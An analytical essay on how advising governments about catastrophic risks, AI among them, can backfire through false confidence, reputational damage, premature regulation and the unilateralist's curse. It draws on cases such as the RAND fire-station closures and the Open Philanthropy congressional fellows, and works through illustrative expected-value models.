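People still disagree about how much the closures contributed to the fires that destroyed large parts of the Bronx. Wallace and Wallace say that the cuts "triggered an epidemic of building fires". In its summary of Flood's book *The Fires*, Penguin Random House blames the withdrawal of fire protection, guided by RAND's models, for fires that displaced more than 600,000 people. But alarms had nearly doubled before the closures, landlords were already abandoning buildings, and the city closed fewer than 2% of its fire companies in 1972. The Wallaces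 reply that the 1972 changes were only part of a longer series of cuts, which fell on the areas that most needed protection.

It is also unclear how much the models are to blame. Segregation by Design argues that RAND was probably incompetent, not malicious, and that officials used its report selectively, closing stations in the Bronx and Harlem but ignoring its recommendations for closures in wealthier areas. The Wallaces connect the cuts to "planned shrinkage", a policy of withdrawing services from poor neighbourhoods so that people would leave. If they are right, New York is also an example of a government using analysis for harmful aims, because the models made a political choice look scientific.

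Neither side is neutral, since Kolesar helped to build the models and the Wallaces campaigned against the closures from the 1970s onwards. The two sides argued in *Management Science* in 1980 without settling the matter. The evidence suggests that the models measured something useful but incomplete, and helped the city justify cuts whose full effects it did not understand. It does not show that the models alone caused the Bronx fires.

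The city could have tested the closures more cautiously. It might have closed a few stations for six months, kept the engines, and promised to reopen any station if serious fires nearby rose by more than a set amount. Officials would then have learned about harms the models had not predicted while they could still reverse the decision. Such a trial is not possible for every existential risk, because a single failure may be irreversible.

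### Which kinds of support are most dangerous?

Risk assessments and expert advice about new technologies are the most likely to cause race effects, especially when they describe what a technology could do for its owner. Advice on how to respond to an accident is much safer, because a plan for shutting down a dangerous AI system, for example, gives no one a reason to build such a system.

An institution's harmful aims matter most when the support is value-neutral, such as forecasting training or general-purpose AI decision tools, because the institution can apply it to anything. Narrower help is safer if it is mainly useful against a danger everyone shares. Helping a dictator forecast protests mainly protects the dictator, but helping one plan for pandemics can protect people in other countries.

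False confidence is a particular problem with numerical forecasts and models, above all when officials use them to decide what they can cut. AI tools could make it more common by producing precise numbers for questions that officials would once have treated as guesswork. Scenario exercises are less likely to create false confidence, since players usually see some of their plans fail. But an exercise can also falsely reassure people if its designers choose a crisis that the government already knows how to handle.

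## Could the attempt discredit the cause or produce bad policy?

Sound advice to a well-meaning government can still do harm, because officials react to who gives it and how. While deciding which institutions to approach, Ian David Moss and his working group thought of three ways this could happen.

A good policy can fail because of who supports it. Suppose a health ministry's scientists have almost persuaded their minister to make DNA-synthesis companies screen orders. An existential-risk group then backs the plan in public, and opponents call it the work of people who fear killer robots. Moss thinks this is most likely to matter where others could already make the change without help, because the group's support could then block a policy that might otherwise have passed.

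A reform can also go wrong in practice. Moss has seen reforms where staff spend time gathering information for decision-makers, but nobody makes sure that anyone uses it. If a ministry asks 200 analysts to spend two hours a week on forecasts that no one reads, it loses the work of about ten full-time staff.

Finally, a failed attempt can prevent a better one. A minister who has seen a bad presentation on AI may refuse to meet the next group. Moss adds that early failures sometimes help later attempts succeed, and he considers all these dangers real but manageable.

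### What makes a proposal risky

*Managing risk in the EA policy space* (Hilton, 2019) gives a longer list of risks, based mainly on experience in Britain. Outsiders can promote bad policies and damage reputations, as well as start races and give dangerous people ideas.

His example of a possible bad policy is lobbying governments to spend more of their aid on bednets, which protect people from malaria. Bednets are a good choice for a private donor partly because bednet programmes are short of money. But governments already pay for some things that do even more good, such as tuberculosis treatment, and might take the money from those. Moving so much money can also disrupt existing programmes.

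Reputational damage is harder to notice, because senior people who dislike an idea rarely explain why. They may lose interest in the idea, distrust the organisation, or oppose the cause on principle if one party adopts it. *Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work* describes another risk, "taking up the space", in which officials expect later groups to work through the first to arrive.

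Hilton thinks most of the risk comes from how and where people make a proposal.

| | Safer | Riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | One idea in a list of possibilities | A strong push for one policy |
| Government's skills | Britain writing a regulation | Britain changing a tax |
| Politics | A left-wing politician proposes a right-wing idea | A right-wing politician proposes it, or an election is near |
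| Allies | Joining a campaign that many groups support | Leading a campaign |
| Precedent | Copying a policy that works elsewhere | Trying something new |

Small proposals are not always safer than big ones. One reader who designs government policy said that campaigners regularly ask for things that cost a few thousand pounds, but that the job rarely allows for anything under £10 million.

Hilton had met researchers afraid to suggest any policy, and inexperienced people planning campaigns that could do harm. He tells researchers to make suggestions and not to worry much, since probably no one is listening. He advises people with real access to policymakers to be more careful and to consult others before acting. He warns them about the "unilateralist's curse", in which the person who most underestimates a danger is the one who acts.

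These are one person's opinions, and they don't show how often anything goes wrong, but they suggest that most decision support is safer than most advocacy. For example, a researcher who offers a ministry several options for an emergency plan it is already revising is on the safer side of most of the table, while a new group that campaigns for an untried AI licence just before an election is on the riskier side.

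### Effective altruism in Washington

The best-documented reputational damage is to effective altruism. Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The organisation gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

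Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote that each of the three senators helping the majority leader with AI legislation had one of these fellows. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay such salaries. A week after Bordelon's report, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, described several well-funded new groups, most of them linked to effective altruism.

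Critics accused the fellows of drawing Congress's attention away from present harms and of helping the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the same network. The second accusation is one of regulatory capture, which happens when an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. For example, a licence that costs $10 million a year would be a nuisance to OpenAI but could ruin a small competitor. Advocates can help large companies in this way without intending to, so their sincerity does little to answer the accusation.

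The reports are good evidence of who paid the fellows but much weaker evidence that the fellows changed any bill. Outside influence was not new either. Lazzaro points out that five technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022.

A second controversy began in early 2024 at NIST, the US standards institute, as it set up the government's AI Safety Institute. VentureBeat, citing two anonymous sources, reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also said that managers had rushed the hiring. But an expert at the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified"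 for institute work such as testing whether AI could help people make biological weapons.

House members from both parties had already complained that NIST had not announced a competition for research grants, one of which might go to RAND. Critics also linked RAND to effective altruism.

The objections did not stop Christiano's appointment. Ars Technica found no public statement from NIST staff suggesting that they might leave, but some may have left quietly, since the government does not comment on staffing. In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute faced job cuts that might have destroyed it. Fortune (2025) reported that it was vulnerable because most of its staff were still on probation, as were the NIST staff who ran a programme for computer-chip factories. This suggests that the institute's reputation was not the main reason for the cuts.

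The accusations have since become more partisan. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group. The report puts Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, at the centre of a network of donors who have spent $5.9 billion. It says they gave more than $611 million to candidates and other recipients, and that 99.8% of the candidates were Democrats. The $5.9 billion is a poor measure of spending on AI policy, because Coefficient Giving also funds global health and other causes. The party split could do more damage, because a Republican office may now hesitate to accept help from a group with the same donors. Two of the four senators with fellows in the 2023 story were Republicans.

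None of these episodes clearly changed a government decision. But an official who leaves a group off an invitation list creates no record, so the damage could be larger than it looks. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) warns that political division weakened the response to climate change and COVID-19. Once people split into camps, there are fewer "surprising validators", people whose support for an idea makes their own side reconsider. Groups that offer decision support can guard against this by working with both parties and disclosing their funding.

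### Rules that are hard to replace

Advocates can also succeed too early. Officials who regulate a technology before they understand it may write rules for the wrong problem. Those rules then get locked in as an agency hires staff to enforce them, companies arrange their business around them, and legislators move on to other issues.

*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* describes how this could happen with AI. Suppose lawmakers ban the release of models that can help someone make a biological weapon. Companies learn to remove the dangerous knowledge and go on building more capable systems. Advocates whose real worry was loss of control now have to regain lawmakers' attention and convince them of another, quite different danger. They also have to win over those who supported the first law because they expected AI's economic benefits to follow once companies had dealt with biological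 weapons.

Others are less worried. Hilton doesn't think blocking a better policy is a major risk in most situations. The head of CeSIA replies in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that AI policy is already partisan and the present rules are already flawed. That is true, but advocates could make both problems worse. A reader of the essay on AI pause advocacy makes the better point that even imperfect rules get people used to treating AI as an unsafe industry that needs oversight.

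Whether to wait depends partly on how long the danger will last. Suppose a flawed rule adopted now would permanently remove a quarter of the yearly risk, while waiting five years would produce a rule that removes half. If the dangerous period lasts 20 years and the yearly risk stays the same, waiting prevents 7.5 years' worth of risk and acting now prevents five. If the period lasts only eight years, waiting prevents 1.5 years' worth and acting now prevents two. On these assumptions, acting now is better whenever the dangerous period is shorter than ten years.

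Whether to regulate early also depends on the size of the risk, because a bad rule does ordinary harm, such as delaying medicines. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% will accept a good deal of clumsy regulation, while someone who puts it at one in a million will want to wait. People who disagree about early regulation are therefore often disagreeing about the size of the risk.

Lawmakers can reduce lock-in by making a rule expire after, say, three years unless they renew it. This gives advocates a chance to correct mistakes, but it also gives opponents a chance to get rid of the rule.

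### Should researchers give their real reasons?

The essay on AI pause advocacy blames much of the danger of lock-in on people who hide why they want a rule. If advocates talk only about biological weapons or biased decisions, lawmakers will try to solve those problems, which could lead to AI systems that are "safe and ethical until they're smart enough to kill you". Lawmakers who understood the real worry could direct experts to work on it and improve the proposals themselves. The author has since changed some of these views.

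A hidden motive can also become public. The essay argues that a plan is bad if it stops working once officials read about it in a newspaper. The Open Philanthropy fellows became a news story partly because of the impression of secrecy, and Lazzaro called the organisation's influence covert.

Many organisations nevertheless fear that they will lose access to policymakers if they are blunt. CeSIA's head has found that almost all the think tanks whose members talk freely to him about existential risk obscure it in public. He mostly disapproves, but thinks it can be sensible to hold back in a first meeting if an official might accept a useful recommendation without believing in catastrophic risk.

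One reader of the essay on AI pause advocacy defended the quieter approach with illustrative numbers. The reader assumed an 80% chance that AI will develop slowly enough for modest rules to help. A quiet strategy would work half the time in that case and never otherwise, while a blunt one would work 5% of the time either way. On these assumptions, the quiet strategy has a 40% chance of success, eight times that of the blunt one.

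The conclusion depends on the 5%, which may be too low. ControlAI's blunt briefings persuaded many British politicians to sign on. A signature is much easier to get than a law, but these politicians were willing to deal with people who talked about extinction.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not led to lasting public action. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. Concern about AI rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they talk about extinction. A campaign that needs mass support might therefore choose those subjects, but it would risk producing rules about jobs and mental health that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

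Some organisations leave blunt talk to others. CeSIA's head praises AI Safety Connect, which runs events alongside the international AI summits, for inviting the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.999%. Some policymakers were shaken, but others might reasonably ask how anyone could know such a number, and might trust the next speaker less.

Researchers therefore have to be candid about their uncertainty and the limits of their expertise. According to the essay on AI pause advocacy, one group's website said that people would more likely than not use AI to hack everything, shut down the internet and cause society to collapse. The essay points out that defenders could also use AI to find and fix weaknesses, and that criminals have little reason to shut down the internet. The group made some changes. If a minister's adviser had shown the original page to a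 security expert, the expert might have dismissed everything else the group said.

Decision support makes it easier for researchers to be open about their motives, because officials can use the work without sharing the researchers' fears. A researcher can tell a ministry that she works on AI because she thinks it could kill everyone, then offer a cyberattack response plan that is useful even if she is wrong about that risk.

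### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics say that researchers who speak openly about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that described "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive and called for serious discussion of actual risks instead. Bristow and colleagues report similar complaints that talk of existential risk diverts money, students and regulators.

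Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. All three ran in the United States between February and June 2024, and the second also ran in Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in style from affecting the results.

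Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed people's views of immediate harms. The June experiment repeated questions from the earlier experiments.

| Question about immediate harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in June |
|---|---|---|
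| Is AI capable of causing them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How significant would they be? (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points fits the distraction charge, and it did not recur in June. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, the rise of 0.18 was the only clear effect in the table. People in every group in the June experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

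The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make the public care less about present harms. They don't show what happens in a legislature. A person can worry about a second danger without worrying less about the first, but a committee with time for ten hearings on AI has only six left for other topics if it spends four on extinction. Lobbying and funding also go on for much longer than it takes to read five headlines.

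The conflict is smaller where the same measure helps with both kinds of harm. Bristow and colleagues find that people on both sides want strong regulation and impact assessments, and think companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. An independent audit could test a model for both bias and dangerous abilities, so a researcher who helps design one need not take time away from either problem.

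### Whose values?

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) makes the deeper criticism that the study of existential risk rests on values most people don't share. Existential risks include the risk of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and people disagree about which prospects are worth having.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known definitions of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp argue that these definitions assume humanity should develop technology as far as possible, perhaps become something more than human, and create enormous numbers of happy beings. Under his original definition, a fair and sustainable society that survived for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

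Cremer and Kemp have limited evidence about what the public thinks. They cite a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories in which actions are judged by their results. Only some of those philosophers would accept Bostrom's assumptions. Cremer and Kemp have better evidence that the field depends heavily on very rich donors and that most of its researchers are in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. They accept that an unusual view may be correct, but think it is risky to give a small group so much influence over everyone's future. The group might recommend responses that do more harm than good, a danger they call "response risk". They want researchers to state their moral assumptions and let a wider range of people judge their proposals.

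Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) adds that stories about extinction favour control by experts and make other ways of governing AI seem less realistic. It examines only one text from each side of the debate, and the one on existential risk came from MIRI, which wants governments to halt AI development or strictly control it. Researchers who prepare forecasts or exercises for ministries may think differently.

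The philosopher David Thorstad argues that policymakers are more interested in existential risk from AI than the arguments for it justify. One of the two main arguments is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replies that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI threatens humanity, researchers have to show that it would be willing to disempower everyone permanently to gain power. He finds that neither the leading informal argument nor a well-known mathematical one shows this.

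He also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster, and it refused. His examples of policy interest include Britain's 2023 summit, more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, and a California bill that passed the legislature. He thinks such interest needs an equally strong argument.

Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt anyone who tells a minister that AI will almost certainly seek power. But gaps in the arguments for a danger do not show that the danger is small, and a model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do acting on its own. Governments also prepare for many disasters that nobody can prove will happen. They need to know whether the risk is large enough to justify the cost of preparing.

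### The interests of people now alive

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley try to answer the title's question without relying on unusual values. They apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution, and count only American lives.

They consider a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least five billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. Since the world will have fewer than nine billion people, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for saving a life is $7 million, so the benefit to 330 million Americans is about

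0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million × $7 million = $1.3 trillion

Agencies value future benefits less than present ones. Even if the whole benefit came after ten years and were discounted by 7% a year, it would be worth $646 billion. About 80% of that, $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the measures are worth the money even to someone who cares nothing about future generations.

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments for no more than standard cost-benefit analysis supports. A government that put future generations above everything else might raise taxes sharply and cut pensions and medical care to reduce existential risk very slightly, and voters would remove it from office. It would also gain surprisingly little, because cost-benefit analysis already justifies many of the best measures, and each extra measure has less risk left to remove.

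They leave a place for longtermist values. Longtermists can argue openly that the distant future matters, and if they persuade citizens, governments can count what those citizens are willing to pay for it. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild.

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should not follow this policy in public while privately pressing governments to go further. Doing so would fail to respect other citizens' preferences, and people already have reason to worry that longtermists with power would sacrifice the present for the future.

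This is a good answer to Cremer and Kemp, because people with very different values want to avoid dying in a catastrophe. It is a weaker answer to Thorstad, because the calculation still depends on an estimate of how much the measures would lower the risk. Shulman and Thornley say that 0.1 points is a low bar, but they don't derive that figure from evidence.

The case is strongest for pandemics, which account for about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in listed costs. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the annual cost of the pandemic measures. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of the chance of extinction.

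AI safety and governance would cost up to $10 billion over the decade. On the same assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000, so even someone who thinks the risk from AI is fairly small could support it. A long delay in AI development is much harder to justify this way. If it cost Americans $5 trillion, it would have to lower the chance by nearly 0.8 percentage points, and a government would need a much better estimate of the risk from AI to know whether the delay was worthwhile.

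## How should a chance of harm enter the decision?

Supporters usually judge decision support by its importance, neglectedness and tractability, but this framework has no explicit term for harm. Moss's working group noticed the gap while planning how to choose which institutions to help. A project that does almost nothing and one that could do either great good or great harm could both score near zero on tractability, although the second needs much more care.

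### The Effective Institutions Project's framework

The group, by then called the Effective Institutions Project, published a framework in which someone with a plan for a particular institution estimates how much good their own involvement would add, subtracts a separate estimate of the harm it might do, and compares the result with the cost. A plan that merely fails does not count as harmful.

The user estimates the probability and size of several harms that had already worried Moss's group, such as crowding out a better attempt. The user also considers whether a failure would make other institutions harder to change.

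The framework's main worked example is a campaign in Zürich. In 2016 the Effective Altruism Foundation launched a ballot initiative to increase the city's aid budget and direct it to cost-effective programmes. A modified version passed in November 2019 with 70% of the vote and roughly doubled the budget, to about $8 million a year.

The Effective Institutions Project measured the results in wellbeing-adjusted life years, which reflect how long people live and how satisfied they are. It estimated the campaign's expected benefit at 40 to 20,000 of these years, allowing for the foundation's early guess that the campaign had a 9% chance of success. It put the harm at no more than 80 years, because there was no rival campaign to spoil. The main danger was that a badly run campaign would discourage similar ones in other Swiss cities. These estimates may be too favourable, since they were made after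 the campaign won and rely partly on the people who ran it.

The median estimate was 1,600 years for every $100,000 spent, compared with 400 for giving cash to poor people and 4,000 for preventing malaria. The campaign was therefore probably worthwhile, but the same money might have done more good elsewhere.

People who have an institution in mind but no plan can use a rougher version of the framework. This version leaves out harm, which depends on the details of a plan, so it gives only an upper limit on the benefit. For the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and vaccines, the upper limit was a reduction in existential risk of about 0.05 percentage points over a century. The Effective Institutions Project thought a reduction of 0.0001 to 0.001 percentage points was more likely.

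The missing term could be important here because the FDA can contribute to a disaster either by approving a dangerous product or by approving a useful one too late. A reform that speeds up approvals would make delays less likely but could make dangerous approvals more likely.

The framework includes no rule for how much risk is acceptable. One reader asked whether a 3% chance of a significant loss should rule out a plan with a larger expected gain. One of the framework's creators called this a hard question and replied that the answer would depend on how much risk was appropriate in the particular case.

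### A simple model

The formula below is an illustration with invented numbers. It gives the expected value, *V*, of trying to influence one decision:

*V* = *a* × *u* × [(1 − *q*)*B* − *qH*] − *R*

Here *a* is the chance of access, *u* is the chance of uptake once the group has access, and *q* is the chance that the changed decision is harmful. *B* is the size of the benefit if the new decision is good, and *H* is the size of the harm if it is bad. *R* is the expected damage to the group's reputation, which the group risks whether or not it changes the decision.

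Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *u* is 0.1, as in the earlier example of a minister and a biological weapon. Let *q* be 0.3, *B* 100, *H* 150 and *R* 0.3. A changed decision is then worth 70 − 45 = 25 on average. The group changes the decision only 2% of the time, so the expected gain is 0.5. Subtracting the reputational damage, *R*, leaves a *V* of 0.2.

| Chance that the changed decision is harmful | *V* with a 20% chance of access | *V* with a 40% chance of access |
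|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 34% | 0 | 0.3 |
| 40% | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 50% | −0.8 | −1.3 |

*V* reaches zero when *q* is 0.34, and nobody can estimate *q* precisely enough to tell 0.34 from 0.30. If *q* is above 0.4, a changed decision does more harm than good on average, so more access increases the loss. A group that doubts its advice should therefore improve it before seeking more influential contacts.

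A positive *V* is not enough to justify the project. If the same people could do something else worth 0.4, this project would do only half as much good. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* gives the example of a first-year medical student who takes charge of an injured pedestrian. The student's first aid may help a little, but the patient is worse off if a passer-by would otherwise have called an ambulance. Researchers should likewise compare their advice with whatever the official would have heard without them.

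Groups may also underestimate *R*, because much of the reputational damage can fall on others. 80,000 Hours gives the example of FTX, a company whose head, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he was making money to give it away. Its collapse damaged the reputation of all the causes he had claimed to help. If a group counted only the third of *R* that fell on itself, it would calculate a *V* of 0.4 instead of 0.2 and wrongly conclude that its project was as good as the alternative.

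*H* may be the hardest number to estimate. *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020) argues that the usual reasons for thinking that a few projects do vastly more good than the rest are also reasons to think that a few do vastly more harm. If one harmful decision in 100 is 100 times as bad as the others, the average harm roughly doubles and *V* falls from 0.2 to −0.7. But if one good decision in 100 is also 100 times as good as the others, *V* rises to 0.7. The result depends heavily on extreme outcomes, for which there is the least evidence.

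### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful groups make mistakes, and several may be considering the same project. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this is dangerous even if every group wants what is best for everyone.

Suppose five groups independently consider telling a head of government about a new kind of weapon, which would start an arms race. If each group has a 10% chance of mistaking this harmful project for a good one, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten groups that are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one went ahead with a harmful project would be 65%.

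A similar problem affects auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimates what the item is worth. The physicist Joseph Rotblat may be a real example of the unilateralist's curse. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

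The simplest remedy is for groups to share their evidence and reasoning. But this takes time, it can spread dangerous information, and the groups may still disagree. A group that can't consult the others can ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, and lower its own estimate accordingly. In one version of the model, where estimates are typically off by one unit, each of two groups should act only if it thinks the project is worth at least 0.54 units. With four groups, the threshold rises to one unit.

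Groups can also agree to follow a shared decision, even if some still disagree with it. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They waited until scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

The choice of rule makes a large difference. The table assumes that each of the five groups also has a 10% chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one, and that their mistakes are independent.

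| Rule | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may act alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority voting is likely to be less reliable than it looks here, because real groups often share donors, training and friends, and so tend to make the same mistakes. Asking a retired civil servant who knows the ministry may help more than asking a sixth similar group. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that a vote limited to those able to carry out a project may be biased in its favour, because people who thought it a bad idea never acquired the means.

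Existing institutions already limit the damage in many cases. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should probably pass it on, because later testing exists to find such problems. A proposal to a legislator is similar, since officials, committees and opponents will usually examine it before it becomes law. Private advice to a leader in a crisis may get no scrutiny. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI belongs in all three categories.

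### The cost of too much caution

If any group can veto a project, good projects will often fail. This almost happened to an early attempt to brief congressional staff on AI risk, as Orpheus and hath discuss in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. In 2023 Orpheus, who was working with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance for advice. Most thought the idea important but confusing, several were in favour, and one fairly prominent person was firmly against it. Orpheus went ahead anyway and had 50 to 70 meetings. Orpheus later complained that the field was too dismissive of newcomers and that this had considerably slowed the field's policy work.

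Experiments have found both too little caution and too much. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with a total of 1,518 people, including elected policymakers and AI researchers. Participants could impose a risky event on everyone, although others might know more about whether it was a good idea. They usually imposed it too often, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes rejected options that looked good. This made them less likely to act too often when only a few people could impose the event and they knew the stakes were high. A few specialist groups deciding whether to approach a government may be in a similar position.

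*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the central result about the curse assumes that people don't allow for it. A group that has already lowered its estimate, consulted others and agreed to follow a majority may therefore be too cautious if it lowers its estimate again. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds that people sometimes cite the curse to stop others from acting.

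Many people have also done good by acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone successes better than lone failures. They also accept that the curse could have done some good in the past by counteracting too much deference to authority. These points support following the majority's judgement in most cases, but not waiting until nobody objects.

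### Small, reversible trials

A trial can show how dangerous a project is before a group commits to it. Suppose the project in the model is equally likely to be fairly safe or dangerous. If it is fairly safe, a changed decision has a 10% chance of being harmful and the project is worth 1.2. If it is dangerous, that chance is 50% and the project is worth −0.8. The project's average value is 0.2, so without more information the group should choose the alternative worth 0.4.

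Now suppose that a trial costs 0.1, including any harm it does, and always reveals the truth. The group can continue if the project is safe and switch to the alternative if it is dangerous. Its expected value is

0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7

Even if the trial gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the expected value is 0.5, which is still better than choosing the alternative straight away.

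Orpheus's trip to Washington was a trial of this kind. Orpheus planned to hold a few meetings and arrange many more only if those went reasonably well. Because polite staff would not say a meeting had wasted their time, Orpheus looked for more concrete signs of interest. Some staff introduced Orpheus to colleagues or shared drafts they were working on, and two of the introductions were to members of Congress. But these signs are little help in detecting harm, because a person who came away with a worse opinion of AI safety might have stopped replying.

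Trials are especially poor at revealing rare harms. If each briefing has a 1% chance of doing serious damage, a trial of 30 briefings has a 74% chance of doing no serious damage at all. It would take about 300 briefings for the chance of at least one such harm to reach 95%, and the group running them might not notice it. Trials also miss harms that happen long afterward, such as a future government misusing a tool, though they can show within weeks that legislators misread a probability.

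Researchers can learn more by looking for near misses. If an official responds to a warning about a weapon by asking how soon their own country could have one, the researchers should stop and reconsider, even if no harm has occurred yet. They can also limit the worst possible outcome without knowing how likely it is, for example by leaving technical details out of a briefing.

A trial also has to be reversible. Officials who hear about a weapon in a briefing will still know about it after the briefings stop. Publicity is hard to reverse too. In its early days, 80,000 Hours promoted "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job to donate), partly because it was an easy way to get publicity. Many people still think this is its main recommendation, although it has said several times that most people should do something else. Bostrom and colleagues warn that even when a group can undo its actions,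 harm may occur before anyone notices, and people may waste effort reversing each other's work.

### Moving to a government post

A government post greatly increases a technical AI safety researcher's chance of reaching policymakers, and probably the chance that they use the advice. It may also make a harmful decision less likely, because colleagues who know the law and the politics can correct bad advice before it reaches a minister. But if the department mainly wants to develop AI faster, technical help could do harm, and better access would increase that harm.

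The main drawback of moving to decision support is usually the research that the person gives up. Someone who often makes important technical discoveries should probably stay in research, but less research is lost when others could easily do the person's work. The benefit of the move also depends on who would otherwise get the job. A researcher adds more to a unit with no AI specialists than to one that has just turned away several good applicants.

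A fixed-term post makes a good trial if the researcher can return to technical work afterwards. In the first few months, the researcher can find out whether managers ask for technical advice and whether anyone changes a draft because of it. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who join key institutions keep up with AI decision tools so they can help introduce these tools later. This would give the researcher something useful to do even if the department has little interest in existential risk.

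### Building a forecasting tool for legislators

A forecasting tool could reach many legislators at once, but they may never use it. Before building much, the team should therefore find a committee that has a decision to make and whose staff want forecasts. Any damage to reputation is likely to be small if the team is open about the tool's errors and does not use it to promote a policy.

The chance of harm depends largely on what the tool forecasts. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) describes a panel of experts on migration, refugees and public health, who warned that mistaken forecasts can misdirect resources and hurt vulnerable people. For example, if a tool underestimates how many refugees will arrive, a legislature may provide too few shelters. When many offices rely on the same tool, they make the same mistake at once, and nobody has an independent forecast that could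 reveal it.

In a cautious trial, the team could give forecasts to two or three committees for six months and ask their staff to write down their own estimates before seeing the forecasts. The team could see whether the tool improves the estimates and whether staff treat a 20% chance as zero. It should keep the software on its own servers during the trial, because once it publishes the code, anyone can copy it and the team can no longer withdraw it.

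The team should also compare the tool with other projects, such as training legislators' staff to use a forecasting tool that companies already sell.

### Advising a head of government

The most dangerous case is a new group that wants to advise a head of government. Its advice could do great good or great harm, and a leader may act on private advice before anyone else has checked it. The group is unlikely to gain access, but that is little comfort if its advice is bad, because it would do the most damage if it did. If other new groups have the same idea, the least cautious may be the first to get a meeting.

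A failed attempt could also spoil the chances of better-prepared groups. 80,000 Hours observes that most people give an organisation so little attention that their first impression of it rarely changes. A leader's office has even less time, so a group that fails may not get a second chance.

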